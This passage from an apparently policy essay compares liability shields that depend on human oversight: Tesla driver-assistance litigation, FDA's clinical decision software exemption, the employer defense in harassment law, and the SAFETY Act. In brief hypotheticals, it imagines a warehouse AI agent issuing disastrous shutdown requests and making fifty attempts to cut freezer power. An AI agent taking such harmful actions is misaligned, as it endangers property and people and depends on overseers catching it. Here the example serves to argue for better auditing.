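In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business federation and its allies argue that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more. They say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the missing safeguards were not standard in the industry. They add that extra braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for phantom dangers and cause rear-end collisions. They warn that if such verdicts stand, manufacturers will leave out useful new features to avoid being sued.

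This argument would be stronger if Level 2 clearly saved lives, which the IIHS studies do not show. Two of the three safeguards were also practical. By March 2020, Cadillac's Super Cruise worked only on specific mapped highways and tracked the driver's gaze with a camera, according to IIHS. Still, no other system then limited which roads it could be used on, so the Chamber is right that Tesla had not fallen behind ordinary practice.

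The case also shows how much victims depend on a company's own records. Tesla denied having some of the crash data the plaintiffs asked for, but an outside researcher retrieved it. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for deliberate violations, according to Electrek. Tesla now faces claims of up to $14.5 billion over its driving systems and other matters. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a driver who died when his Tesla hit a parked fire truck, avoiding another jury trial, as reported in 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

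Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have replaced this uncertain protection with a statutory one, limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowing punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Making the supervision real

One remedy is to require carmakers to check that the driver is watching the road. UN rules for advanced Level 2 systems allow hands-free motorway driving only with constant driver monitoring, according to S&P Global. In the United States, regulators have mostly acted after the systems were in use. Fortune (2025) reports that they recalled 2.3 million Teslas in 2023 because Autopilot did not do enough to alert inattentive drivers, and then investigated whether Tesla's fix had worked. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB called for stricter performance standards.

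Earlier versions of Tesla's FSD monitored drivers mainly by checking for pressure on the steering wheel, which people defeated with purpose-made gadgets. Recent versions mainly use a camera inside the car. Cameras are harder to fool, but Koopman notes that drivers have worn sunglasses to hide their eyes or held a phone up in front of the road.

IIHS rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, give both visual and audible warnings, and slow the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. It also must not work if the driver has turned off emergency braking. Of the 14 systems in its published ratings, none was good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The ratings cover cars from 2021 to 2024, including Teslas with software that predates the 2023 recall. They show that dividing liability by level of automation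 had put little pressure on carmakers to make driver supervision work, even though the driver's responsibility depended on it.

The institute's 2020 guidelines also recommend locking drivers out of the system for the rest of the trip once they ignore too many warnings. The definition of "trip" matters because a rule that treated each shift out of Park as a new trip would not have stopped McGee's trick with the gearshift.

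A different approach is to keep drivers involved instead of catching them when they stop paying attention. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Drivers of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This was a survey, so the effect on actual driving may be smaller.

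Koopman would change what counts as the driver's fault. He separates limitations, which drivers understand and can easily handle, from misbehaviors such as sudden swerving or acceleration. He argues that a failure should count as a design defect if an ordinary supervisor could not reasonably have corrected it. He also wants the car itself to prevent operation outside the conditions it was designed for, because a driver cannot be expected to know exactly when worn lane markings become too faint for the camera.

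Legislators could turn this principle into a presumption of defect. If a victim showed that the automation was on and had failed in a way that left an ordinary person too little time to react, the manufacturer would have to prove that its design was sound. The manufacturer would then lose much of its protection whenever the driver was supposed to supervise the system but could not do so in practice.

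Such a rule might not have decided the Florida case, because McGee would have had about 11 seconds to stop if he had been looking. The complaint was that Tesla let him look away. To cover that complaint, the presumption would also have to apply when the monitoring failed to detect an inattentive driver, or detected one and did too little. Koopman suggests checking for both failures after any crash attributed to inattention.

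He would also close the loophole by regulating any car that works like a robotaxi as an autonomous vehicle, even if its maker calls it Level 2. Robertson suggests that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a company exaggerates what its automation can do. The damages would be small compared with those for a death, but such a suit can make a company pay before anyone gets hurt.

Better data would make all of these rules easier to judge. IIHS argues for a federal database of cars with partial automation, linked to crash and insurance records, and supports fuller reporting of whether the automation was in use.

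### Cars without a driver to blame

Robotaxi companies lack the liability shield that companies selling supervised driving systems have. At Level 4, the passenger has no duty to watch the road, so the company cannot blame an inattentive customer. If the shield steered companies toward safety, robotaxis might be expected to be less safe than supervised cars.

Waymo, the largest American operator, has crash rates 68% lower than human drivers, according to research that IIHS published in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) took robotaxi crashes from mandatory federal reports and human crashes from police records. These are hard to compare because around half of crashes involving human drivers go unreported, while robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes until the rules changed in 2025 (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).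 The researchers had to filter the reports to make the comparison fair.

This does not prove that liability made Waymo safe. Waymo also uses more kinds of sensors than Tesla and drives only in areas it has mapped, which may explain its safety. A company that trusts its cars is more willing to take on liability for them, so safety may lead to accepting liability as much as the reverse.

Tesla's own robotaxis have a far worse record. Osmonbekov reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, around eight times the average rate NHTSA records for American drivers. If the human rate were doubled to allow for unreported crashes, Tesla's would still be about four times as high, although 14 crashes is a small sample. Neither Waymo nor Tesla can blame a customer behind the wheel when its robotaxi crashes, so something other than who is liable must explain the difference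 between their records.

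## Clinical software, where the exemption depends on a doctor's review

Since 2016, American law has exempted some medical software from government review if a doctor can check the reasons for its advice. A doctor reading a chart usually has years of training in the decision at hand and more time to notice a mistake than a driver supervising a car at highway speed. If human review can justify lighter rules for AI anywhere, it should be able to do so here.

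### The four conditions

Clinical decision support software helps doctors and nurses make decisions, for example by warning that two drugs interact or by ranking treatments for arthritis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of it as a medical device, which can mean that the developer needs the agency's permission before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the definition of a device. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a software function now falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these conditions:

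1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

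The conditions about data are fairly easy to check. A program that analyzes an X-ray is a device, while one that analyzes the radiologist's written report may not be. The fourth condition is harder to check because it concerns the developer's intent. The software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" review, so it can qualify even if most doctors never look at the reasons for its recommendations.

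Unlike Aguirre's outline, the Act lets the health secretary end the exemption for a particular function if the secretary finds that function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and allow a comment period.

### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

The exemption covers only FDA review, so a patient who gets the wrong treatment can still sue, usually the doctor or the hospital. The claim is for malpractice, or professional negligence, so the court considers what a competent doctor would have done. Following the software is not a complete defense, especially if it displayed its reasons and a competent doctor would have spotted the flaw.

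The patient can also sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The unsettled question of whether software is a product complicates the defect claim. The developer will also argue that the doctor made the decision. The fourth condition strengthens this argument, because the developer can say it designed the software for doctors who would use their own judgment. Meeting the condition may therefore reduce the developer's share of the damages, much as the driver's duty to watch the road reduced Tesla's share in Florida. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* describes a related effect in Australia, where the clinician's independent role helps shield developers from regulators.

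Full FDA review can protect a company from lawsuits better than avoiding review does. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's most demanding process, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Exempt software gets no such protection. Most developers lose little by using the exemption, though, because AI devices mostly reach the market through easier routes that generally don't block those claims.

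According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, trade groups for health care providers were lobbying the FDA in October 2026 to hold technology companies, rather than providers, responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. The groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their AI.

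### How the FDA has read the conditions

Congress did not define "independently review". FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) suggests that doctors would probably not have to understand the code, and that it would be more reasonable to require enough transparency for them to see the clinical basis for a recommendation. In an early draft, quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, the FDA said the user should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. Few doctors could do that with a machine-learning model that weighs hundreds of variables.

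The FDA issued its final guidance in September 2022. McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) took it as a sign that more products would be regulated. The agency was worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It suggested that exempt software give a prioritized list of options rather than one specific answer, according to Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023). In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis*, Thompson, a lawyer, said the FDA was "desperately trying" to separate overconfident software from more tentative software.

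Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). HealthExec's *Gottlieb* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wanted the agency to look at how software presents its analysis instead of how doctors might use it. That would make the exemption easier to apply, but the FDA would no longer consider what doctors actually do with the software.

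In January 2026 the FDA partly relaxed its position on software that gives a single specific answer. Such software still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment.

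The change is defensible, since padding a list with inferior treatments would not help anyone. But the developer now has to judge when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition no matter how good its explanation is, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it.

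The FDA gives many examples, including these:

| Outside FDA enforcement | Regulated as a device | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs, provides the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies or identifying the best matches | Whether the doctor can check the basis |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Time to review |
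| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |

The statute exempts the chemotherapy software. The heart and antibiotic programs on the left benefit from the FDA's new leniency toward software that gives a single answer. A future commissioner could withdraw that leniency without a vote in Congress.

Telling doctors that an algorithm learned from a lot of data is not enough to exempt it. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA counts it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record or which variables mattered most.

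Still, the current test is easier to meet than the one in the early draft. A doctor might learn that a model performed well on patients like hers without being able to tell whether it is right about the one she is treating.

### How companies stay outside regulation

The exemption seems to have influenced which products companies build. By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". No one really wanted to go first, she said, and companies were choosing administrative work, or tasks that follow established guidelines, until the agency clarified what it would require.

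Some mortgage lenders behaved similarly, refusing to make loans outside the safe harbor when nobody knew how large the legal risk was. Some companies are going ahead anyway. Aidoc, for example, is developing a generative feature that interprets chest X-rays, which puts it under FDA review.

A company can also change how it describes a product. Innolitics, a consultancy that has worked on more than 70 FDA submissions, reports in *Is my software a medical device?* (2026) that prospective clients ask whether they can avoid device classification through how they "scope and market" their platform. Marketing the same function differently would be compliance theater, but scoping might mean removing a risky function, which would be a real design change.

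Two other vendors, the electronic health record companies Epic and Cerner, had tools in use by 2022 to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Epstein Becker Green, the FDA had cleared neither tool, and a Michigan Medicine study found that Epic's performed worse than advertised. The FDA's current guidance treats sepsis alarms as devices, partly because decisions about sepsis are so urgent.

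This evidence shows companies responding to the boundary, but most of it comes from lawyers and consultants, whose clients are the companies most concerned about regulation. It also lacks a comparison with what those companies would have built without the exemption. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) points out that some of the software Congress exempted had arguably never been subject to FDA regulation. The makers of that software may have changed nothing. A better test might compare the American and European versions of the same product, because the EU classes such software as at least a moderate-risk device, according to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*.

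### General models that act like medical devices

A general chatbot can give medical advice even if its developer never meant it for doctors. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's rules for exempt software, then presented a range of clinical scenarios. The models still readily gave the kind of advice that would make a program a medical device.

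Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the experiment is still a reason for caution about any exemption that relies on a developer's stated purpose. General-purpose models come with disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for health decisions, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The Cures Act exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot advising patients could not use it. In practice, though, the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, MedTech Dive reports.

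A disclaimer on a general model would not satisfy Aguirre's "narrow" condition, which also depends on how the developer trained the system.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper grades risk both by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of a wrong output. This approach combines autonomy with potential harm, unlike Aguirre's passive and narrow conditions. A passive program that recommends a lethal dose would score high on consequences. But the paper does not settle which generative tools count as devices, and the FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also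 stresses that the paper is for discussion and does not change policy.

### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

The exemption protects patients only if doctors notice when the software is wrong. In 2023 Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

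Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. The explanations sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which was a clue that the model was wrong, but they did not reliably help clinicians reject its advice.

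Experienced doctors are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

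Neither experiment tested exempt software, since a program that analyzes images counts as a device. Highlighted patches on an X-ray are a cruder explanation than the studies and patient details that the FDA recommends. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients than in a test, but in a real clinic they are interrupted, and a doctor with too many patients can lack the time to review even routine decisions.

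*A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* similarly argues that the line between software that recommends a decision and software that drives it blurs easily. Tools that need no formal approval can therefore still become the main basis for a decision.

Suppose two hospitals use the same program, which makes 50 bad recommendations a year at each. Doctors at one hospital read the supporting studies and catch 40 of them, so 10 reach patients. Doctors at the other accept most recommendations after a glance and catch only 10, so 40 reach patients. The program qualifies for the exemption at both hospitals because it gives doctors the same explanation.

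A safe harbor for AI could instead require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to see whether their software meets the fourth condition. Such a test could run at the pace of a normal working day, include some deliberately wrong recommendations, and measure how many of them users reject. For the warehouse agent, the developer would mix a few disastrous shutdown requests into the night manager's forty and count how many of the disastrous ones he approved.

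## Workplace harassment, where the shield depends on having procedures

In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some sexual harassment suits if they take reasonable care to prevent harassment. Employers usually try to prove this care with a written policy, a complaint procedure and training, which most large American companies now have. Yet the sociologists Dobbin and Kalev report in *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (2020) that about 40% of women say they have experienced harassment at work, the same share as in the 1980s.

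### What the employer must prove

Beth Ann Faragher worked as an ocean lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990. Two of her supervisors repeatedly touched female lifeguards and made lewd remarks to them. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer is vicariously liable when a supervisor's harassment makes the workplace hostile or abusive, which means the employer must pay for the harassment even if it took care to prevent it.

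The employer can escape or reduce this liability through an affirmative defense with two elements:

1. The employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or other safeguards, or to avoid the harm in some other way.

The employer must prove both. It cannot use the defense if the harassment led to a "tangible employment action", such as firing, demotion or an undesirable reassignment. When the harasser is an ordinary co-worker, the employer is liable only if it was negligent, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Finds Employers Liable for Sexual Harassment for Supervisors*.

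The Court announced the same rule that day in *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Warshawsky's *Ellerth and Faragher* describes the two rulings as a substantial expansion of employers' liability. The Court therefore raised employers' baseline liability and created the shield at the same time, as Aguirre wants legislatures to do for AI.

Boca Raton had adopted a harassment policy in 1986 but still did not qualify for the defense. The city never distributed the policy to the beach staff, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when they complained. City officials also made no attempt to track the supervisors' conduct. The Court ruled that no one could reasonably consider this adequate care.

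But the Court also wrote that an employee's unreasonable failure to use a complaint procedure would "normally suffice" to prove the second element. Lower courts had to decide how good the procedure needed to be.

The rule remains in force. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, withdrew its 2024 harassment guidance in January 2026 but noted that the withdrawal did not affect Supreme Court precedent (EEOC, 2026).

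### Most companies already had procedures

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) reports that by 1998, 95% of companies had a procedure for harassment complaints and 74% had training. The defense can't have caused companies to adopt these measures before it existed, although they may have anticipated it. *Take a Closer Look* (Zhou, 2025) recounts that in a 1986 case, the Supreme Court suggested an employer would have a stronger argument if its procedures did more to encourage victims to come forward. In 1991, Anita Hill testified on television that Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas had harassed her, which made companies more worried about lawsuits and bad publicity.

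As with qualified mortgages, nearly universal adoption is weak evidence that the shield changed anything. The new rule also took effect nationwide at once, so there was no exempt group of employers to use for comparison.

The defense may have done more to preserve existing practices than to spread new ones. Zhou cites a 2018 analysis of 74 harassment training courses, which found that most still centered on material from the 1980s and 1990s about the law and how to avoid litigation. If a course already satisfies judges, the employer has little legal reason to pay for a better one.

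Early surveys of federal workers gave no sign that training and complaint procedures reduced harassment. Both were almost unknown in federal workplaces in 1980. By 1987 three-quarters of the workers had completed training, and by 1994 four-fifths knew how to file a complaint. The share of women who reported at least one of six specific kinds of harassment in the previous two years was 42% in both 1980 and 1987, and 44% in 1994. Training may have made women more likely to recognize harassment, which could hide a real decline.

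### Whether the measures helped women

Dobbin and Kalev tried to avoid that problem by tracking how many women were in management instead of reports of harassment. Women often quit after someone harasses them, so a measure that reduces harassment should leave more women in management over time. In 2002, they surveyed 805 private employers about when they had introduced each measure. They combined the answers with yearly federal counts of those employers' managers by sex and race, from 1971 to 2002.

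They then compared each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, adjusting for its other personnel policies, its workforce, and trends in its state and industry. On average, they could follow a workplace for at least seven years after adoption. Only 18% of the yearly observations came from workplaces with all three measures in place, so they could estimate each measure's effect separately.

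The table combines these results with percentages from the 2020 article. The changes are relative, so a 5% fall would reduce a group's share of managers from 20% to 19%.

| Measure | Average change in women managers | Where the change was largest or clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure | Fewer Asian-American women, no clear change for other groups | Workplaces with the fewest women managers: black women down 14%, Hispanic and Asian-American women down 10% |
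| Training for managers | White women up 6%, black and Asian-American women up 5% | White women up 16% where women managers were fewest, and other groups up 14–16% where they were most common |
| Training for all employees | White women down 5% | Workplaces with the most women managers |

The training for all employees typically listed forbidden behavior and explained the penalties. Dobbin and Kalev think it provoked a backlash by treating men as likely offenders. In laboratory studies, men who had scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often became more accepting of harassment after such training.

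Manager training covers much of the same law but treats trainees as people who can help, teaching them to spot early signs of harassment and step in. The content of this training probably mattered. If managers promoted more women just because they learned from any special training that the company values equality, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it did not.

Complaint procedures may have backfired because complaining is dangerous. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who complained faced retaliation. Companies rarely move or fire the harasser, and many demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than courts use in harassment suits. Women who file complaints also end up in worse jobs and worse health than women who don't, though this may be partly because women report the worst cases.

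The 2020 article calls the standard measures "managerial snake oil" that does more harm than good. This claim is stronger than the 2019 results justify, at least for complaint procedures. Of the four groups of women, only Asian-American women lost ground on average, and Hispanic women gained in the workplaces with the most women managers.

The number of women in management is also an indirect measure of harassment. It misses harassment of women who never become managers, and it can change for unrelated reasons. A company might introduce a complaint procedure because harassment is getting worse, in which case some women would have left anyway. Still, if complaint procedures greatly reduced harassment, more women would probably stay and be promoted, and the data mostly do not show that.

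Most of the companies adopted these measures before 1998, so the study tests the measures rather than the legal defense. The defense does little to favor manager training, the one measure that seemed to help. In *Shaw v. AutoZone* (1999), a federal appeals court found that an employer had taken reasonable care because it had given the employee a handbook with a harassment policy and she had signed for it. An employer that can win this way has little legal reason to train its managers.

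### Measures that might work better

Bystander training teaches everyone to step in when they see a problem. In studies on college campuses and in the US Army, people who had taken it were more likely to say months later that they had intervened. These results rely on self-reports, and neither setting is much like an office.

Even a good measure can lose its value once the law requires it. Since 2018 New York City has required employers' harassment training to cover bystander intervention, and the city offers a free online course. The course takes 45 minutes and covers five topics, according to Dobbin and Kalev, whereas the successful bystander programs used several hours of live training on intervention alone. Employers can therefore meet the requirement with a course that nobody has shown to work.

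Another option is an ombuds office, which hears complaints confidentially and is outside the chain of command. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened one in 1973, and by the early 1980s it received 500 complaints a year. More than 90% of the people who used it wanted an informal, confidential process, and most said they just wanted the problem to stop. Victims will use such an office, but these figures don't measure how much harassment it prevents.

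### A shield that rewards silence

To meet the second element of the defense, an employer must show that the victim unreasonably failed to use its procedure or protect herself. This gives employers a strange incentive, because a procedure that employees are afraid to use can help the employer more in court than one they trust. In *Moore v. Sam's Club* (1999), the employer lost the defense after conceding that the employee had taken full advantage of its procedures.

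A good procedure can still benefit an employer if early complaints let it stop harassment before it becomes serious enough to support a lawsuit. But few victims complain. Zhou cites a 2016 EEOC report in which about 30% of victims reported the harassment and at most 13% filed a formal complaint. If courts required a formal complaint, at least 87% of victims would risk losing their claims.

Some courts come close to requiring employees to complain through the channel their employer has designated. In a Florida case, employees of the supermarket chain Publix told three mid-level managers about their supervisor's touching and kissing. The court ruled that these reports did not count because the company's policy named other people to receive complaints. In another case, a railroad employee lost after going first to her union representative.

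Kimberly Ellerth, whose case is one of the two the defense is named after, reacted as many victims do. According to *Idle Rights* (Marshall, 2005), she confided in her husband and parents, told colleagues and clients, and once confronted her supervisor. She did not tell the company why she had left until three weeks after she resigned.

An AI shield with a similar second element would work even worse. Suppose the developer of the warehouse agent could escape liability by showing that nobody had used its channel for reporting dangerous behavior. The developer would then benefit from making the channel hard to find. The wholesaler, who owned the fish, might not even know that an agent was running the refrigeration.

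### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) offers a general explanation of how procedures can satisfy the law without changing much. The process begins with a vague law, such as a ban on discrimination that does not specify what an employer must do. Companies respond by creating visible structures, such as policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices, to show that they take the law seriously. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures until they are standard among reputable companies. Judges then start to treat the structures as evidence that a company obeys the law, which gives companies even more reason to adopt them and lets companies help set the standard that courts apply to them.

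*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested the last part of this account on 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded each time a judge took an employer's structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure worked. In the federal trial courts, the share of opinions with at least one such instance rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

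Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. The study's estimates imply that an employee with that average chance would have had about a 20% chance if the judge accepted one structure without examining it, and a 19% chance if the judge examined and approved it. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer almost as much as an approved one. If the judge found the structure inadequate, the employee would almost certainly have won something.

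These figures don't prove that the structures decided the cases. A judge who already favored the employer might have mentioned its policy to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern, which was stronger among liberal judges, who generally favored employees more. The study also provides little evidence about the 1998 defense itself, since the sample ends a year later and only 15% of the opinions involved a hostile workplace.

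In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy told the victim to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". Boca Raton had lost two years earlier partly because its policy had the same reporting flaw. In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy* (2001), a jury sided with the employee, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The appeals court said that distributing a policy was "compelling proof" of reasonable care unless the policy was defective or the employer had adopted it in bad faith.

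### Courts that looked behind the policy

Other courts have demanded more. In *Clark v. UPS* (2005), a federal appeals court said judges must examine whether a policy was effective in practice. It expected a policy to require supervisors to report harassment, allow informal as well as formal complaints, let victims bypass a harassing supervisor, and provide training. A company can write all four features into a document, and Zhou objects that even this court did not assess whether the employer had successfully put its policy into practice.

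Courts have also been more understanding of victims who did not complain at once. In *Greene v. Dalton* (1999), a Navy employee waited a month to report eleven days of harassment that included a sexual assault. The appeals court refused to dismiss her case for the delay and left the question to a jury. In *Gorzynski v. JetBlue* (2010), another appeals court ruled that an employer does not automatically win when a victim complained to her harasser instead of the other people listed in its policy.

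William Amlong, who represented Faragher, wrote in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* about seven years after the ruling that the defense had become a fact-intensive way of imposing liability fairly. Zhou views the defense much less favorably and wants to abolish it. She cites a study of 213 cases that found only one in which a court applied the defense and decided for the employee. That count understates victims' chances, because an employee can also gain when a judge sends the case to a jury, as in *Greene*. But the results vary so much between courts that an employer has no clear legal reason to do more than the most lenient judges require.

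Edelman's critics accept much of her account but think it is too pessimistic. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers do not always cause harm when they reshape legal duties. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

Enforcement seems to be part of the answer. Some federal contractors made agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that these agreements increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programs did little. Officials could check whether a company had met its goals, and the company had to answer for missing them.

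Leadership may matter too. In the US armed forces, women who said their leaders made an honest effort to stop harassment reported less of it and thought complaint procedures and training worked better. Part of the reason may be that women who experience little harassment have more reason to think well of their leaders.

### Telling a working procedure from a paper one

A procedural condition is easy to meet without effect when a company can prove it with documents it wrote itself and nobody measures the result. The same problem could affect AI bills that require developers to publish safety documents. In a harassment case, a court or auditor would need evidence that is harder for the employer to produce on demand:

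| Easy to show | Better evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| A written policy | Employees at the site know whom to tell, and can avoid telling the harasser |
| A complaint procedure | What share of victims use it, and what happens to harassers afterwards |
| A ban on retaliation | Whether people who complained still have jobs as good as before |
| Training records | Whether managers step in more often than they did before the training |

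The number of complaints is a poor measure by itself. A company might receive none because it has no harassment or because everyone is afraid to complain, and a better procedure can raise the number. When the University of Pennsylvania announced that harassment victims could use its ombuds office, complaints jumped, and so did the number of cases it resolved.

An auditor could compare complaints with an anonymous survey. If 100 employees described harassment in the survey and only five had complained, one victim in twenty would have used the procedure. The survey should ask about specific acts, as the federal surveys did, because people disagree about what counts as harassment. Dobbin and Kalev warn that even then, women in workplaces where harassment is rampant may deny that it is happening.

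An AI auditor could have an advantage here, because an agent's actions can leave a record whether or not anyone complains. If the warehouse agent's logs showed fifty attempts to cut power to the freezers and the developer's reporting channel had received two reports, the auditor would know that nearly all of the attempts had gone unreported. That comparison would require the complete logs, not the developer's selection.

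## Anti-terrorism technology, where the shield depends on government review

Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company that sells an anti-terrorism product can have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) review it before any attack. Approval limits what the seller would owe if the product failed during an attack. The seller therefore knows in advance whether its product qualifies, whereas employers learn whether a harassment procedure was good enough only after someone sues them. Aguirre wants an agency to approve AI developers' safety cases in much the same way that DHS approves these products.

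### The problem Congress wanted to fix

A bomb detector that misses one bomb could expose its maker to claims from thousands of people. After September 11, 2001, insurers were still working out how to price terrorism risk, so companies could not easily insure against losses on that scale. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) argued that the risk of lawsuits had slowed the development of technology that might save lives.

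The act is therefore meant to get more products built and used. Unlike Aguirre's safe harbors, it does not favor one kind of design over another. Any product, service or software can qualify if its purpose is to prevent, detect or deter terrorism, or to limit the harm it causes.

### Designation and certification

DHS can grant two levels of protection:

| | Designation | Certification |
|---|---|---|
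| What DHS considers | Seven broad criteria | Also whether the product works as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use |
| What the seller gains | Its liability for an attack cannot exceed the insurance that DHS requires it to carry | Also a presumption that it is immune from claims over a defective design or a failure to warn |
| What a victim can do | Sue for damages up to the cap | Defeat the presumption by proving that the seller deliberately deceived DHS |

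Designation also bars punitive damages and requires courts to subtract from the award whatever victims receive from their own insurance or from government benefits. Only people with physical injuries can claim for pain and suffering. Under DHS's reading of the act, victims can sue only the seller over how the product performed, not the companies that bought or used it.

Certification is based on the government contractor defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that federal policy overrides state law on design defects when the two seriously conflict. The defense normally covers contractors that build to the government's specifications. The SAFETY Act extends it to companies that design their own products and sell them to private customers.

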